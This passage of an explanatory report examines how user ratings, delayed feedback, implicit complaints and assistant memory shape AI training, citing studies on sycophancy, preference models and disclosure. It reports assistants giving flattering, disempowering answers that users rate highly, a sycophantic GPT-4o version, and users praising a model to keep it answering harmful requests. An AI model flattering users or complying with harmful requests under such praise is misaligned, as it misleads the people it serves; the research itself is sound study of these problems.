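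The higher ratings for risky conversations don't prove that people prefer risky answers, either. Someone who confides in Claude about a break-up may rate any sympathetic reply highly, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious one. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across topics, so more generous ratings in conversations about relationships can't be the whole explanation. They also raise the possibility that some people really want to defer to an AI. Their definition, like the two-self model of overlong sessions, puts a person's deeper values ahead of what they want at that moment.

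### Regret that never reaches the developer

People who regret following an answer can report that only by going back to the conversation, and most probably don't. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with a difficult message and get flattering drafts that take their side, while another 1,000 get candid ones. In each group, 100 people rate their draft immediately. The flattering drafts get 90 thumbs-ups and the candid ones get 70.

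Later, 300 people regret sending the flattering message and 100 regret sending the candid one. If 5% of them return to press thumbs-down, the final shares of thumbs-ups are

flattering: 90 / (100 + 15) = 78%

candid: 70 / (100 + 5) = 67%

The flattering draft still looks better, although people regretted it three times as often. A developer could correct for this by asking a random sample of users about the message a week later.

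Asking users again later would not help with false beliefs. Most users who seemed to have adopted one showed no regret, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes, so they would probably give the same answer a week later. Asking again works only if something has happened in the meantime to show them that their first answer was wrong.

For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people install a browser extension that prompted them to rate their conversations with AI assistants. It requested a second rating when they opened an email that resembled an earlier conversation, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. Over two weeks, this produced 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

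Trust in the answer fell in 32 of the 71 cases, rose in eight and stayed the same in 31. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned that the policy no longer applied. Another raised a rating after reading several papers on the subject. On average, trust fell by 0.38 points on a five-point scale. This was the only significant change among the five qualities the researchers compared, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing five.

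More than two-thirds of the conversations were about homework, and people who emailed about the same topic hadn't necessarily acted on the answer. One participant said the repeated surveys had made them more aware of how readily the AI agreed with them, so the surveys may also have lowered some ratings. The study is therefore better evidence that developers can collect delayed ratings than that such ratings are usually lower.

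### Do preference models reward the same answers?

Developers usually train an assistant on scores from a reward model, also called a preference model, rather than directly on thumbs ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also favours disempowering ones.

They had Claude write 3,600 conversations designed to elicit a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. For each of these, they generated 32 replies and used best-of-N selection, which chooses the reply that the preference model scores highest out of N. A larger N gives the preference model more influence over the result.

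Suppose 40% of replies are disempowering and N is 4. A preference model whose scores are unrelated to disempowerment will pick a disempowering reply 40% of the time. One that always scores disempowering replies lower will pick one only when all four are disempowering, which happens 0.4⁴ = 2.6% of the time. One that always scores them higher will pick one whenever at least one of the four is disempowering, which happens 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% of the time.

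Anthropic's model behaved much like the one that ignores whether replies are disempowering. Giving it more replies to choose from barely changed the share of disempowering ones it picked. It therefore did not show the preference for such replies that the raw thumbs ratings suggest, but using it to train an assistant would not remove the behaviour either. The grader that classified the replies was inconsistent, and the artificial conversations were extreme by design, so the result may not hold for everyday requests.

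### Feedback in the user's next message

Many users who never press a button still react to an answer in their next message, for example by asking for axis labels missing from a chart. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied this implicit feedback in two public collections of conversations. In 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

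Praise was rarer and less trustworthy. In LMSYS, a collection from a website where people test models against each other, some users praised the model for answering a harmful request to encourage it to continue. These users were acting strategically, but they wanted to influence the next answer, whereas raters who misreport to steer a shared model want to influence a future version of the assistant. Training on these users' praise would make the model more willing to comply with harmful requests.

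Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either from scratch or using the complaint, and trained two small models on the rewritten answers. They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on 500 longer, more detailed requests from WildBench. GPT-4 scored the models' answers.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, from scratch → with complaint | WildBench, from scratch → with complaint |
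|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved the MT-Bench score in three of the four comparisons and lowered the WildBench score in all four. Liu and colleagues conclude that this kind of feedback is a noisy training signal.

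Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the scoring instead. They took good answers and planted a single error in each. In one example, they cut the last few words from a database command for deleting inactive accounts, so that it would delete every account. They then asked a model to improve the answer, with or without simulated feedback explaining the error. They repeated the test with real complaints from public conversations.

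| Model and data | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Smaller model, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Larger model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

Models unsurprisingly do better when told how to fix an error. Being told only that something was wrong also helped, by about three percentage points for the larger model and ten for the smaller one.

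The researchers then had another AI model judge the two improved versions without seeing the feedback. When the larger model was answering real complaints and only the version with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that version 34% of the time. It tended to favour changes in style, and it did worst on errors that models could not correct without help. The researchers suggest that users supply knowledge the models lack, so a model can neither produce the correction nor recognise it.

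The evidence from real conversations is weaker than the evidence from planted errors. People who checked whether the problem had been fixed agreed well with the automatic check on planted errors, but only slightly better than chance on real complaints. A real user can also be wrong, in which case doing what they asked would count as a success but make the answer worse.

### Why both findings can hold

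A complaint can help repair the answer it refers to without teaching a model much about how to answer other people's questions. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a vegan recipe is better for that user, but a model that learned to make every recipe vegan would be worse for most people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to remove such personal requests, and their filter classified only 48% of the real complaints as applying to everyone who asked the same question. Liu and colleagues trained on complaints without this filter.

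Automatic evaluation may also have understated the benefit. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare pairs of answers. It scored the answer that used the complaint higher only 19% of the time when given just the original request, but 48% of the time when also given the complaint. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from judging answers against a request that left out what the user wanted.

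But poor judging probably isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-4 scored both sets of test questions and complaints helped on one of them. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are detailed enough to need no guesswork, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models, so they can't rule this out. A better test would be to train one model with the filtered complaints and another without them, then check both for known errors.

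### Long-term satisfaction in practice

After its promise about long-term satisfaction, OpenAI described its goals more fully in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company says it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

Return visits can be misleading here, as on video platforms, because someone may return to an assistant for its good advice or because it always agrees with them. According to The Decoder, return visits counted in favour of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. To tell the two reasons apart, OpenAI would have to ask people how the advice turned out.

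*Position* (2026), a paper on training assistants for well-being, proposes that every provider offer at least one optional mode that learns from later outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals. It cites a study in which people readily followed an assistant's personal advice but were no better off for it. An optional mode would let people choose in advance which of their judgements the assistant should follow, though those most attached to an agreeable assistant may be the least likely to switch it on.

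### What people tell an assistant that remembers

Many assistants now keep notes about their users, which gives people another reason to act strategically, because anything users mention may affect answers to unrelated questions months later.

Some users manage this record deliberately. In interviews for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), users of AI companions described deleting conversations from the chatbot's memory to shape what information it had about them. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) examines how disabled adults decide what to tell an assistant. These adults were relieved not to have to repeat themselves, but they set boundaries because the assistant brought up their disability where it didn't belong. How much they disclosed also depended on whether they had in mind the assistant or the company behind it.

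An assistant that treats its notes as complete will draw the wrong conclusions about people who delete conversations to keep something private. If someone deletes every conversation about their illness, the assistant may suggest a holiday or an exercise plan that doesn't suit them, because nothing in its notes distinguishes them from a healthy person.

Memory can also lead people to reveal more. Several of the companion users said they had shared more than they originally intended because they felt understood. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes a possible mechanism, in which the assistant mentions a detail it remembers, the user confirms it, and the assistant stores the confirmation for next time. Removing these mentions reduced later disclosure among simulated users. In a five-day experiment with real people, *Tailored to you* (2026) found that memory made no difference to how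 much participants said they had disclosed, although a count of what they wrote suggested that those whose assistant had memory may have revealed more.

Even an honest preference can mislead an assistant that remembers it for too long. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests what happens when an assistant stores a request such as "keep it brief" and applies it to later questions about health, money or safety. The user may have been tired of long emails and never meant to give up a warning about a medicine. They don't know that the assistant left the warning out, so they can't complain about it and may well give the short answer a thumbs-up.
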